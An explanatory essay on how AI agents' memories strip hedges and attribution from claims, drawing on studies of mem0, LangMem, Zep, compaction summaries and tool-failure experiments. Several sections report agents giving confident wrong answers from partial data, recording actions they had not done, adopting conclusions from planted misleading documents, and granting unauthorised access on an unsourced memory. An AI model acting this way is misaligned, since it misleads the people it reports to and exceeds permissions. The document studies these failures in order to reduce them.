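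The reasoning behind the separation is simple. Let r be the probability that someone recollects whether the source was truthful, and f the probability that, without this recollection, the person accepts the statement because it seems familiar. If the two influences are independent, then

- the probability of accepting a statement from a truthful source is r + (1 − r)f, and
- the probability of accepting a statement from an untruthful source is (1 − r)f.

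Subtracting the second expression from the first gives r, and either expression then gives f. Suppose f is 0.6 and r is 0.5. People then accept 80% of the statements from truthful sources and 30% of those from untruthful ones. If r falls to 0.1, the figures become 64% and 54%. Belief in the untruthful sources' statements has risen by 24 percentage points, although they are no more familiar than before. Belief in the truthful sources' statements has fallen, much as it did for the trustworthy articles at Yale.

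Begg and colleagues found that source recollection and familiarity influenced belief independently. Conditions that made it harder to use memory of the source reduced the contribution of recollection but left that of familiarity the same. Familiarity can therefore make people accept a statement they would reject if they remembered its source.

Warnings can cause a similar problem, because they usually repeat the claim they correct. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed younger and older adults health claims labelled true or false, some once and some three times. Soon afterwards, older adults were better at remembering that a claim was false if they had seen it labelled false three times rather than once. Three days later, the extra warnings made them more likely to remember it as true. The repetitions had made the claim more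 familiar, but the older adults no longer remembered the label well enough to counteract this.

The test measured whether people remembered the label rather than whether they believed the claim. Later work also suggests that corrections rarely do more harm than good. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (2017), Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky asked people how strongly they believed myths before and after reading corrections. Belief fell sharply after the correction and partly recovered over the following weeks, more so in older adults, but did not rise above its original level.

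## How does a user's remark become a plain fact when an agent writes its memory?

An agent loses the source of a memory at a particular step, when software replaces one piece of text with another, so anyone who keeps both versions can compare them. The office manager said, "I think the supplier contract renews in March, Priya mentioned it." The words "I think" and "Priya mentioned it" can disappear when a model extracts facts from the conversation, when it merges a new entry with an older one, and each time it summarises an earlier summary. Even before these steps, while the full transcript is still available, a model can be wrong about who said what.

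### Who said what in the full transcript

During the November session, the remark is under the user label, so a model that writes a note about it has the information to name the speaker. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models use such information, with a word-pair task adapted from research on reality monitoring in people.

In half of the trials, the prompt contained two words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, it contained one word and a blank, which the model had to fill with its own word. The model then had to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the prompt) or "internal" (its own). The team tested six downloadable models, which were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

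In the first experiment, the question about the source came straight after the word pair, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models recognised their own words every time, but they did less well with supplied words. Llama 3.3 got at least 94% of these right, while the smallest Gemma model got only 48% right in one version of the test. In many of the errors, the model miscopied the word from the prompt and then called the wrong word internal, which is arguably correct, since the model had produced that word.

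The second experiment added a delay. The model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, then answered questions about them in the same conversation. Each question showed only the first word of a pair, so the model had to use the earlier messages to work out where the second had come from. In some conversations, the software told the model after each answer whether it was right. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

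| | Words supplied by the user | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of both | 66.4% | 47.6% |

In ordinary use, an agent rarely gets feedback on whether it has remembered a source correctly, so the first row is the closest match. In that row's conversations, the models credited more than 60% of their own words to the user.

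Most of this gap came from a preference for one answer. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on the user's words and 0% on its own without telling them apart at all. To separate ability from preference, Ranjan and colleagues calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of its own words that a model calls internal, F is the share of the user's words that it calls internal, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If the real source makes no difference to the answers, H equals F and d′ is 0. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. One version of Gemma 3 27B credited every one of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A model with no preference for either answer would reach 2.0 by getting about 84% of both kinds right.

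The models' confidence did not help identify the errors. After the delay, their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 6.

If an agent mistakes its own words for the user's, its guess gains a false source that makes it look better supported. Suppose the agent had remarked in November that contracts like this usually need 60 days' notice. If it later attributes that remark to the manager, it may save "User says notice is 60 days". People who developed a chatbot's idea in writing tended to make the opposite mistake and claim the idea as their own. In word-pair tasks, though, people also tend to make an error like the agent's, mistaking words they imagined for words they saw.

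The word-pair test was harder in one respect than attributing the manager's remark. The models also copied the supplied words, so both kinds of word appeared under the assistant label, and only the earlier user message showed which ones had been supplied. But assistants often repeat what users tell them ("Noted, the contract renews in March"), so the same difficulty arises in ordinary conversations.

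Single words are very different from remarks about contracts, and the six models are older and smaller than those that companies now use for demanding agent work. Ranjan and colleagues also used the default context window length of the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that length, the model would have lost some early word pairs and could only have guessed about them. The results show that some models use a transcript poorly when they have to recall a source, but don't give an error rate for current agents.

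### Instructions for extracting facts

Whether a memory names the speaker also depends on the software's instructions to the model. Most of the documented instructions for fact extraction require the model to record facts but let it decide whether to name the speaker.

Mem0's *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* shows developers how to write their own instructions for mem0. In its sample for a customer-support agent, the customer writes "My order #12345 hasn't arrived yet" and the model should store "Order #12345 not received". The stored version omits that this is the customer's claim, so a support agent that reads it later can't tell whether the customer said so or the courier confirmed it. The sample is only for developers to adapt, but the guide recommends including such examples because they show the model what to do.

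A more recent page, Mem0's *Custom Instructions*, suggests using the instructions to keep out "casual chatter" and "irrelevant details". This is a sensible way to keep greetings out of the store, but a model deciding what to keep from the manager's message could easily treat "Priya mentioned it" as chatter and the renewal date as the fact.

Requiring short, separate facts can have a similar effect. mem0_rust, a version of mem0 written in Rust, includes the instruction "Each fact should be atomic (contain one piece of information)". The manager's sentence contains a date, a doubt and a source. A model that follows the instruction strictly might store "The supplier contract renews in March" and "Priya mentioned the contract" as two entries, and a later search for the renewal date might return only the first.

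The same prompt instructs the model to use "I, me, my" when it stores information about the user. An entry such as "I approve all supplier contracts" then keeps the manager's words without the label that showed who "I" was. An agent that reads this entry as its own note could mistake the manager's authority for its own.

MenteDB, another memory product, prompts a model to write memories "understandable without the original conversation". Its category for facts covers "ANY confirmed information stated as true". An unconfirmed remark doesn't fit that description, so the model has to leave it out, put it in another category, or store it as if someone had confirmed it.

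Some products also use a fixed form with no space for the source. In LangChain's *How to Extract Semantic Memories*, a guide to LangMem, the sample form has a subject, a predicate, an object and an optional context. The manager's remark would become:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Supplier contract |
| Predicate | renews in |
| Object | March |
| Context (optional) | |

The context field could hold a note such as "the user thinks so, from Priya", but the sample instruction, "Extract user preferences and any other useful information", includes no request to put one there.

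Preferences are much less likely to lose their source. In LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, the user says "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" and LangMem stores "User prefers dark mode for all applications". The entry still mentions the user because the fact is about the user. Another example on the page, which uses a form with a context field, records that the user "explicitly stated" the preference. A developer who tests memory software only with preferences could therefore conclude that it keeps attributions, and not notice what it does with a remark about a contract.

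Mem0 has since changed its extraction method. *Mem0*, an independent review of the product's code last updated in May 2026, found that the extraction model now reads both user and assistant messages and returns an attribution with each new memory. The instructions also warn against storing echoes, which presumably means saving a fact again because the assistant repeated it. These changes help, but the software doesn't record which message an entry came from. Even an entry attributed to the user wouldn't show that the manager heard the date from Priya, unless the model wrote that into the text.

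The new method also makes the attribution more important. Mem0's *The Memory Layer for Personalized AI* describes "agent-generated facts" as "first-class", so the store gives an agent's statements about its own completed actions the same standing as a user's statements. If an agent wrongly reports that it has sent the cancellation letter, that report can enter the memory alongside the manager's remarks.

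### What memory products stored

Kwon tested how two products, mem0 and LangMem, and a verbatim store handle casual messages. In the messages, a fictional employee named Alice had become an administrator of a computer system. Kwon worded this news in five ways, from a polite request to remember it to an aside in a message about a broken coffee machine. Both products used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the facts.

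Both products stored all five messages as plain statements and left out the speaker. The coffee-machine message said that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin last week". The calendar date is useful, but it also makes a casual remark look like an official record. An agent that reads "last week" in January may take it to mean a week in January.

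None of the five messages contains "probably", "I think" or any similar wording, although Kwon describes them as hedged and concludes that the products turned doubtful remarks into confident facts. One reads "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", which is informal but not uncertain. The test is therefore good evidence of attribution loss but provides little evidence about the loss of hedges.

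The verbatim store kept the attribution in all five cases, but the scoring guaranteed this result. Kwon counted an attribution as lost only if the stored text contained neither words such as "said" or "noted" nor the label "user:", and the verbatim store puts "user:" in front of every user message. Keeping that label is a real advantage of the design, but Kwon's result adds no further evidence for it.

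To find out whether the extraction model was to blame, Kwon ran mem0 with four different models on the same five messages.

| Extraction model | Stored without a word of doubt | Stored without attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Kwon relies on the middle column and concludes that changing the model makes little difference. But the original messages contained no words of doubt, so even a perfect copy would count as stored without them. The right-hand column does measure a loss, and the models differed on it. GPT-4o mini kept wording such as "a user noted" in three of the five cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama never did. These differences are rough because there were only five messages.

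Kwon's test of Zep is more informative about hedges because its messages contained them. Zep stores information as a graph, a network whose links represent dated relationships between people and things. Kwon gave Zep claims about twelve fictional people, using three kinds of wording.

| Wording of the claim | Flat facts in the graph |
|---|---|
| "Probably an admin" | 0 of 12 |
| Attributed to a user | 12 of 12 |
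| "Rumor has it" | 11 of 12 |

Zep turned the attributed claims into links such as "X's clearance was set to admin", and most of the rumours into "X was promoted to admin". It also kept the original messages, so an agent or person could still look up the wording. For "probably", the result of zero means only that the graph didn't contain the claim as a plain fact. Zep may have stored it as uncertain or left it out.

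The difference may come from where the words stand in the sentence. "Probably" is inside the claim about Alice, whereas "a user said" and "rumor has it" come before a claim, so a model that extracts the claim can cut them and still have a complete sentence. "I think" and "Priya mentioned it" can be cut from the manager's remark in the same way, so they may be especially easy to lose, although the Zep test didn't include "I think".

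Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote the preprint alone, and the tests used a handful of invented messages. The tests show that these products can remove the speaker from a remark, but not how often this happens in real conversations. Kwon also found that an extraction model kept more hedges when instructed to, so the loss isn't inevitable.

In an independent study, *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memory entries, without editing them, that models had written from long conversations in two public collections for testing memory software. For each entry, they checked whether the conversation up to that point supported its full meaning. Of the 391 entries they could settle, 78 (20%) were unsupported or contradicted.

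In one conversation, Sharon Brown "aspires" to establish a sports academy, but the model writing the memory recorded that she "is actively building" it. A separate remark described her friends and family as generally supportive, and the model recorded that they supported the academy, which nobody had said.

The 20% covers every kind of unsupported meaning, including wrong dates and invented connections, so it doesn't measure how often hedges are lost. Two language models made most of the judgements, and a third resolved disagreements. People checked a sample of the judgements and agreed with 96% of those.

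The writing models in this study also cited the messages behind each entry, but these citations were often incomplete. The cited messages alone did not support 42.5% of the entries in one collection and 51% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added other messages from earlier in the conversation, about 60% of those entries had support. An agent that checked only the citations would therefore have treated many supported entries as unsupported.

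### Merging with older entries

Suppose the memory software extracted the claim correctly in November and stored "The user thinks, from something Priya said, that the supplier contract renews in March." In December, the manager writes, "Remind me in January, since the contract renews in March." The software now has a second version of the claim, stated without doubt, and must decide what to do with the first.

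LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* says that a memory system must reconcile new information with what it already holds, by deleting, updating or consolidating older entries. In LangMem, this works as follows:

1. The software searches the store for entries similar to the new conversation.
2. It gives a language model those entries together with the conversation.
3. The model returns new entries and changes to old ones.
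4. The software applies the changes.

By default, the model may rewrite an entry that is "outdated or contradicted by new information". A model could easily treat the manager's December message as a newer version of the November entry, even though the two don't contradict each other. If the model keeps the December wording, the entry loses the doubt and Priya's name, although the manager has learned nothing new about the contract. LangMem's tool for managing a store keeps a history of changes, so a developer could recover the earlier wording, but an agent that searches only the current entries would not see it.

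The search step makes such mergers likely because it tends to match hedged and unhedged versions of a claim. Memory software typically converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares texts by the angle between their embeddings. A score of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Kwon used the embedding model from the mem0 tests to compare several sentences with "Alice's clearance is admin".

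| Compared sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same claim attributed to someone | 0.95 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0.91 |
| The same claim in other confident words | 0.90 |
| "Alice is not an admin" | 0.78 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

Adding "probably" to a claim changed the score no more than rewording the claim did. A simple classifier could still separate hedged from confident claims without error, so the embedding did contain the difference. But a search that ranks entries only by similarity doesn't use that information, so it can't favour the more careful version.

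Merging can also correct a memory. In another test, Kwon wrote conversations about Alice, who became an administrator and later lost the role. When both events were in the same conversation, mem0 and LangMem stored the change correctly in all four cases. LangMem recorded that Alice's role was "viewer" and that she had briefly been given the higher role. When the conversation didn't include the later change, both products kept the old role in all four cases.

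In April 2026, mem0 stopped merging entries by default. The extraction model can now only add memories, and Mem0 writes that "nothing is overwritten". According to the code review, the older instructions for updating and deleting entries are still in the software, but the standard process doesn't use them. Kwon ran the experiments between April and June 2026, so they may reflect either method.

Under the new method, a carefully worded November entry stays in the store after the December message. But the store then contains two entries about the renewal date, and a later search may return only the plain one. If it returns both, the agent may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

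### Summaries of summaries

Compaction adds another risk because it can happen many times during one task. The second summary condenses the first together with whatever has happened since, and by then the model can no longer see the manager's original message. Three successive summaries might read as follows:

1. "User thinks the supplier contract renews in March (heard from Priya)."
2. "User says the supplier contract renews in March."
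3. "Supplier contract renews in March. Next step: draft cancellation letter."

Each version reasonably shortens the one before, and someone comparing only the second and third might see nothing wrong. A model can drop "heard from Priya" in any round, and no later round can restore it from the summary.

Neither Anthropic's nor Inspect's default instructions specifically call for naming who supplied each item, and Anthropic's describe the whole transcript as the model's own writing. This could make a model more likely to treat the manager's remark as its own finding, the reverse of the error Ranjan and colleagues found. Their experiments didn't involve writing summaries, so they can't show which tendency would be stronger.

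Liu and Zhao followed memory entries as they were rewritten through several rounds of extraction and merging. They counted changes in when an event happened and in its status, meaning whether it was planned, uncertain or had taken place. The table gives the share of entries affected.

| Model and type of change | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
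| Qwen3 30B, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Some increase is unavoidable when errors accumulate. If each rewriting changed the status of a share p of the remaining entries, then after n rewritings the share changed would be

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of five rewritings changed entries at the rate seen at extraction, 58% of Gemma's entries and 47% of Qwen's would change. The observed figures are much higher, which suggests that later rounds did more damage than the first. This may be because the model was then working from shorter text, with fewer clues about what the speaker had meant.

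That comparison is only rough. Liu and Zhao don't claim that rewriting caused the trends, because the set of entries, the writing model's settings and the range of cited messages also varied between rounds. Their count of status changes covers other changes besides lost hedges, such as turning a completed event into a plan. They also studied entries in a memory store, which may change differently from the running summary of an agent's task.

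Doing these jobs in the right order can reduce the damage. According to the review *Mem0*, the product's plugin for coding agents saves part of the transcript just before compaction, so the extraction model can work from the original messages instead of a summary. The plugin also saves parts of the transcript at regular intervals during a session. If one part ends just after the manager's remark, and the manager's next message is "Sorry, Priya says it's May", the extraction model will store March without having received the correction.

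## When does a tool's output deserve to be remembered as an observation?

In the contract example, the transcript shows that a web search returned a forum post giving a notice period of 30 days, but it doesn't show the contract's terms. "The search returned a page that says 30 days" is an observation because it reports a tool event, meaning something that happened when the agent used a tool. "The notice period is 30 days" repeats the content that the tool delivered, so it is testimony from whoever wrote the post.

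A note can slide from event to content in steps that each look like ordinary editing:

1. "On 3 November, a web search returned a forum post that says the notice period is 30 days."
2. "A forum post gives the notice period as 30 days."
3. "Web search: notice period is 30 days."
4. "Notice period is 30 days."

One way to tell event from content is to ask whether the sentence would still be true if the contract said 60 days. The first two versions would still be true, but the last would not. The third is the most misleading because it names the wrong source. The search engine only found a stranger's forum post, but "web search" sounds more like a check than "forum post" does.

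Wang and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. So a log showing that the forum post led to a cancellation letter doesn't establish that the post deserves to be remembered as an observation either.

### Databases, sensors, calculators and models

Other tools need the same distinction, but they go wrong in different ways.

| Tool | What the agent observed | What the note may become | Typical errors |
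|---|---|---|---|
| Contract database | On 3 November, the supplier's row gave 31 March as the renewal date | Contract renews on 31 March | Old or mistyped row, misread query, missing rows |
| Temperature sensor | The sensor reported 21°C at 9:00 | The server room is at 21°C | Faulty sensor, or the temperature has since changed |
| Calculator | 31 March minus 30 days is 1 March | Send the letter by 1 March | Correct arithmetic on wrong inputs |
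| Language model | A second model, asked about the contract, answered "30 days" | An expert confirmed 30 days | Invention, or agreement with a guess in the question |

Database errors can be hard to notice because the response looks normal. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to one commercial database, asking for vice-presidents at companies of a certain size. The correct query returned 28,417 records. A query that used "vice_president" instead of the database's own code, "vp", returned none. A query that wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, exactly as many as a query with no size range, so the server evidently ignored the size condition. All four responses had a success code and no error message.

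If a misspelled database query returns nothing, an agent may save "there are no vice-presidents at companies this size" as a fact about the world. A useful record of a database lookup therefore has to include the query as well as the answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes software for checking tool results, reports that agents often take even plain-language failure messages, such as "No results found" or "Service under maintenance", as correct final answers.

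A calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. The 1 March deadline is calculated from a renewal date and a notice period. If the renewal date has an 80% chance of being right, the notice period has a 60% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Yet "Send the letter by 1 March" looks more definite than either input.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that agent software often confuses how a claim arrived with why anyone should believe it. They describe the justification for a claim P as its warrant:

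warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

Here O is the set of observations behind the claim P, and I is the set of admissible inference rules that lead from O to P. A step strengthens the warrant for P only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Passing a claim through a tool does not by itself add either.

Semantic laundering happens when a claim with weak warrant passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant without gaining any observations or rules to support it. Taken literally, this is impossible, because under the paper's definition such a claim keeps the warrant it had. The description makes sense if "strong warrant" means the status the software gives the claim.

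Suppose an agent hasn't seen a contract but suspects that its notice period is 30 days, and consults a tool named "contract expert". The tool passes the question to a second language model, which hasn't seen the contract either, and the model answers "30 days". The software labels this answer as tool output, just as it would label a database row, and the agent treats its guess as confirmed. If the notice period really is 30 days, the agent is right by luck. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to the Gettier problem in philosophy, which concerns beliefs that are justified and true but don't seem to count as knowledge, because their justification isn't properly connected to what makes them true.

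They sort tools into three classes:

- An observer reports the state of the outside world, as a sensor or database query does. Its results can count as observations.
- A computation transforms existing observations by fixed rules, as sorting or filtering does. Its results can count too.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does. Its results can't count as observations, however good the model is.

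Their main argument, the "theorem of inevitable self-licensing", makes three assumptions about software that ignores these classes. The software treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it. It also decides whether the agent may assert a claim outright, may assert it with conditions or must decline, and statements written by language models can influence that decision.

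Suppose the agent produces a claim, p₁, and sends it to a tool that contains a second language model. The tool returns p₂, which counts as an observation under the second assumption and can help decide the standing of p₁ under the third. One model-generated claim then gets its standing from another, without any new observation of the world. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular, and say that a better second model wouldn't help because it would still produce claims, not observations.

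This position paper contains no measurements and describes its result as "architectural, not empirical", so it can't show how often agents launder claims or how much harm results.

### Problems with the three classes

The argument shows that software of this kind permits self-licensing, which is a good reason to redesign it, but "inevitable" is too strong a word. The third assumption is only that model-written statements may influence a claim's standing, and the proof gives one way they could. An agent whose only tool is a calculator, for example, has no second model to consult.

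The observer class also gets more trust than it deserves. A database query returns the state of the database, though Romanchuk and Bondar write that it returns "actual external world state". Priya's remark would be laundered through an observer if an employee typed it into the contracts table, because the agent could then retrieve it as a row with a date and no mention of Priya. The paper's sample code gives an observer's result strong warrant only if its status is "confirmed", but doesn't show what would confirm it.

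A search engine is both an observer and a generator. It observes which pages match a query, but those pages contain claims by people or language models. Classifying the whole tool as an observer would count the forum author's claim as an observation, while classifying it as a generator would lose the fact that the page exists. Classifying each sentence in the note works better, because "the page says 30 days" can then count as an observation without "the notice period is 30 days" also counting as one.

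An agent's own memory raises the same difficulty. When software returns saved notes as tool results, an old guess gets the same label as a database row. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied a store to which an agent could only add records. The store started with some false records, and the agent wrote every later false record itself, in good faith, from what it had read. The share of false records still reached 99%. This is evidence that the kind of loop Romanchuk and Bondar describe can run through memory, although a store that allows deletions may behave differently.

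The claim that a second model can never help is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the agent gives "30 days" an even chance. The second model's answer changes the odds according to

new odds = old odds × P(answers "30 days" | true) / P(answers "30 days" | false).

If the second model gives this answer in 80% of cases where it is true and 40% of cases where it is false, the odds double and the probability rises from 50% to 67%. If it repeats whatever the agent suggests, the two percentages are equal and the probability stays at 50%. Agreement is therefore evidence when the second model has a record of being right and doesn't just repeat the agent's suggestion. Romanchuk and Bondar deliberately exclude a model's quality as a ground for belief, but a measured error rate is an observation about the model, like a sensor's known margin of error.

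The second model may also have read something the agent hasn't. If the "contract expert" can open the contract, its answer passes on new evidence, though it may misread the clause. A rule that marks every generator's output as weak would treat that answer the same as a guess.

### Do agents notice a faulty result?

*Tools Fail*, a 2024 paper, described silent tool errors, in which a tool returns wrong output without an error message. Several 2026 experiments measure how agents respond to them.

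Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and deliberately introduced faults. The agents ran on two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model, and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 6% to 26%.

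When the agent was refused permission, 15% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, and in 78% the agent gave no result, usually reporting the problem instead. When the tool returned only part of the data, the share of confident wrong answers rose to 38%. In one task, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

The agent correctly summed the rows it had but mistakenly treated them as all the rows. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, though the agent invented nothing. They call the underlying process "silent ingestion", meaning that an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and then builds on it. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

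To check whether the content made the difference, the researchers changed only what the tool returned at a given point. Misleading partial data led to wrong answers in 35% of runs, compared with 16% for a message that the data was unavailable. The type of fault accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, which fits their conclusion that the type of fault matters more, but other factors accounted for most of the variation.

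In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on work from an e-commerce business. Each agent continued from the same record of earlier tool calls. At one point in the record, the researchers either left a value correct or replaced it with a plausible wrong value or a visible failure. They did this for 167 values. The table gives the range across the ten models.

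| Value in the record | Agent noticed a problem | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 72–83% |
| Plausible but wrong | 21–34% | 28–40% |
| Visible failure | 47–59% | 51–56% |

Agents rarely noticed the wrong values, and noticing was often not enough. When an agent did notice, it completed the task in 66% of runs if it called the original tool again and 39% if it didn't. The test was designed so that a repeated call could recover the right value, but a stale database would return the same wrong value every time.

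Agents also noticed wrong numbers more often (34%) than categories that were too broad or too narrow (10%). A wrong category may look odd only to someone who remembers the rest of the case, which a short note usually leaves out. Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values because an agent can't recognise one without evidence from another time. A note without a date creates the same problem.

Telling an agent to be honest helps only when it has a sign that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Confident wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% when permission was refused but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning about a suspect result became less confident, and many mentioned the warning, but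 they usually gave a number anyway. Among warned agents, a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70% to 18%. The prompt made no difference when agents had no evidence of a fault.

That paper's evidence comes from simple arithmetic. The number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that don't, should equal the total. If the database in Ye and Dang's example ignored the badly written size range in both queries, each query would return 160,884 records, and the sum would be twice the total. The check could still miss the misspelled job title, because zero records with that title plus all the records without it equals the total.

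### Do agents judge the reliability of search results?

A faulty database query and an unreliable web page need different checks, because a search tool can work perfectly and still return an unreliable page. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web at length and write reports. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion, such as that a chemistry program has a feature it lacks. They added these documents to the agent's search results to simulate the unreliable material already on the web.

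The agents used two research programs, each with three models. Without the documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With a single document, an average of 55% did. In tests with up to three documents, the apparent source made some difference:

| Version of the false documents | Reports that adopted the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Research paper from a prestigious institution | 61% |
| Research paper from an obscure source | 46% |
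| Online post from a prestigious institution | 38% |

The agents gave more weight to a document's style than to its publisher's standing, although anyone can imitate the style of a research paper. They gave posts less weight but still adopted the posts' conclusions in more than a third of reports. Fact extraction can remove even the clue that style provides.

Five models with access to search, including the three that powered the agents, had classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check them. So during a long task, an agent can accept a claim that its own model would reject if asked to verify the document. The test doesn't show how well models detect false claims in general, because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents on which all five models agreed.

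Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source's name. They gave 13 downloadable models two conflicting versions of an invented fact and asked which was right. Their measure of preference was

P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses version A. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them preferred a claim with any named source to one marked "No source available".

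Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all the models shifted towards it and away from the government agency's. The effect nearly disappeared when the claim appeared once with two users named as its sources, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to how many people agreed. Several copies of the 30-day claim in a memory store could have a similar effect. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and they are smaller and older than those behind leading agents.

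### From a faulty result to a stored memory

None of these experiments tracks a faulty tool result into a stored note and then into a later session. The agents in *RITE* inherited a history, but the history still showed which tool had returned each value. Zhu and colleagues come closer, because one of their research programs, WebThinker, compresses what it finds into a document memory that it uses later in the same task.

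Zhu and colleagues suggest that this compression may sometimes discard a false claim. When the false documents appeared in the first search, 28% of WebThinker's reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 53% for DeerFlow, a program that passes retrieved documents on more directly. But in the WebThinker records the researchers inspected, the agent also recalled misleading evidence from early in the task and used it in the report.

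*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that after compaction, agents treat facts that a tool established and inferences that the summarising model added as equally factual. The paper traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Since the analysis covered only failures, it doesn't show how often agents act on summary entries without harm.

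In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a language model that extracted facts for storage accepted corrupted records that a simpler program, based on fixed text patterns, had rejected. The resulting harm to the agent's performance was larger, but in this small test it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of Earth science tasks, varied how much of the tool history an agent kept word for word. Keeping a long but limited stretch scored 13.7 points higher than aggressive compression, which often separated numbers from their sources. It also scored 5.3 points higher than keeping everything, because with the full history, numbers the agent had already rejected reappeared in later calculations.

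## What does an agent do with a claim that has lost its source?

In January the office manager's agent has to decide when to send the cancellation letter, and its note gives the renewal date without a source. The agent can act on the note, look for other evidence, or tell the manager that it isn't sure. Kwon put agents in a similar position and varied only the wording of a false claim in their memory, so the share of wrong decisions indicates how much each agent relied on the claim.

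### One false claim in seven wordings

The main test uses an agent that controls access to a company's resources. The four clearance levels, from lowest to highest, are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory describes her as an admin. For each of her requests, the agent compares her clearance with the level required, then grants the request, denies it, or escalates it if it can't reliably determine her clearance.

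Kwon put the memory directly into the prompt, without any memory software, so these results concern only how models read a note. Each of five models made 72 decisions per wording. The table shows how often they granted Alice access she shouldn't have had.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
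| Same claim, "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Same claim, credited to the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Same claim, "rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same claim, "a user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same claim, "recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

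All five models scored 0.81 because each accepted the plain claim completely and they all received the same requests. An agent that fully accepts the claim grants whatever an admin may have and a viewer may not, so its score depends on the mix of requests. When Kwon instead tested every clearance level equally, the same behaviour produced a rate of 0.67 among requests above Alice's real clearance, because the agents granted editor and admin requests but refused owner requests.

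Four models treated "a user states" almost exactly like the bare claim, while Claude Haiku granted far fewer requests with that wording. The models accepted a claim falsely credited to the "system of record" as readily as one with no source. Because they already granted requests at the maximum rate with the bare claim, an official source couldn't have raised the rate, and this comparison can't show whether models trust an official record more than a user.

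The hedges had a much larger effect. "Probably" stopped both Claude models from granting any unauthorised request and cut the rate by at least half in the other three. Changing "a user states" to "a user thinks", which still mentions the user, reduced the rate to zero in every model. If the same holds for the manager's contract, the "I think" in the original remark mattered more than the label showing that the manager had typed it.

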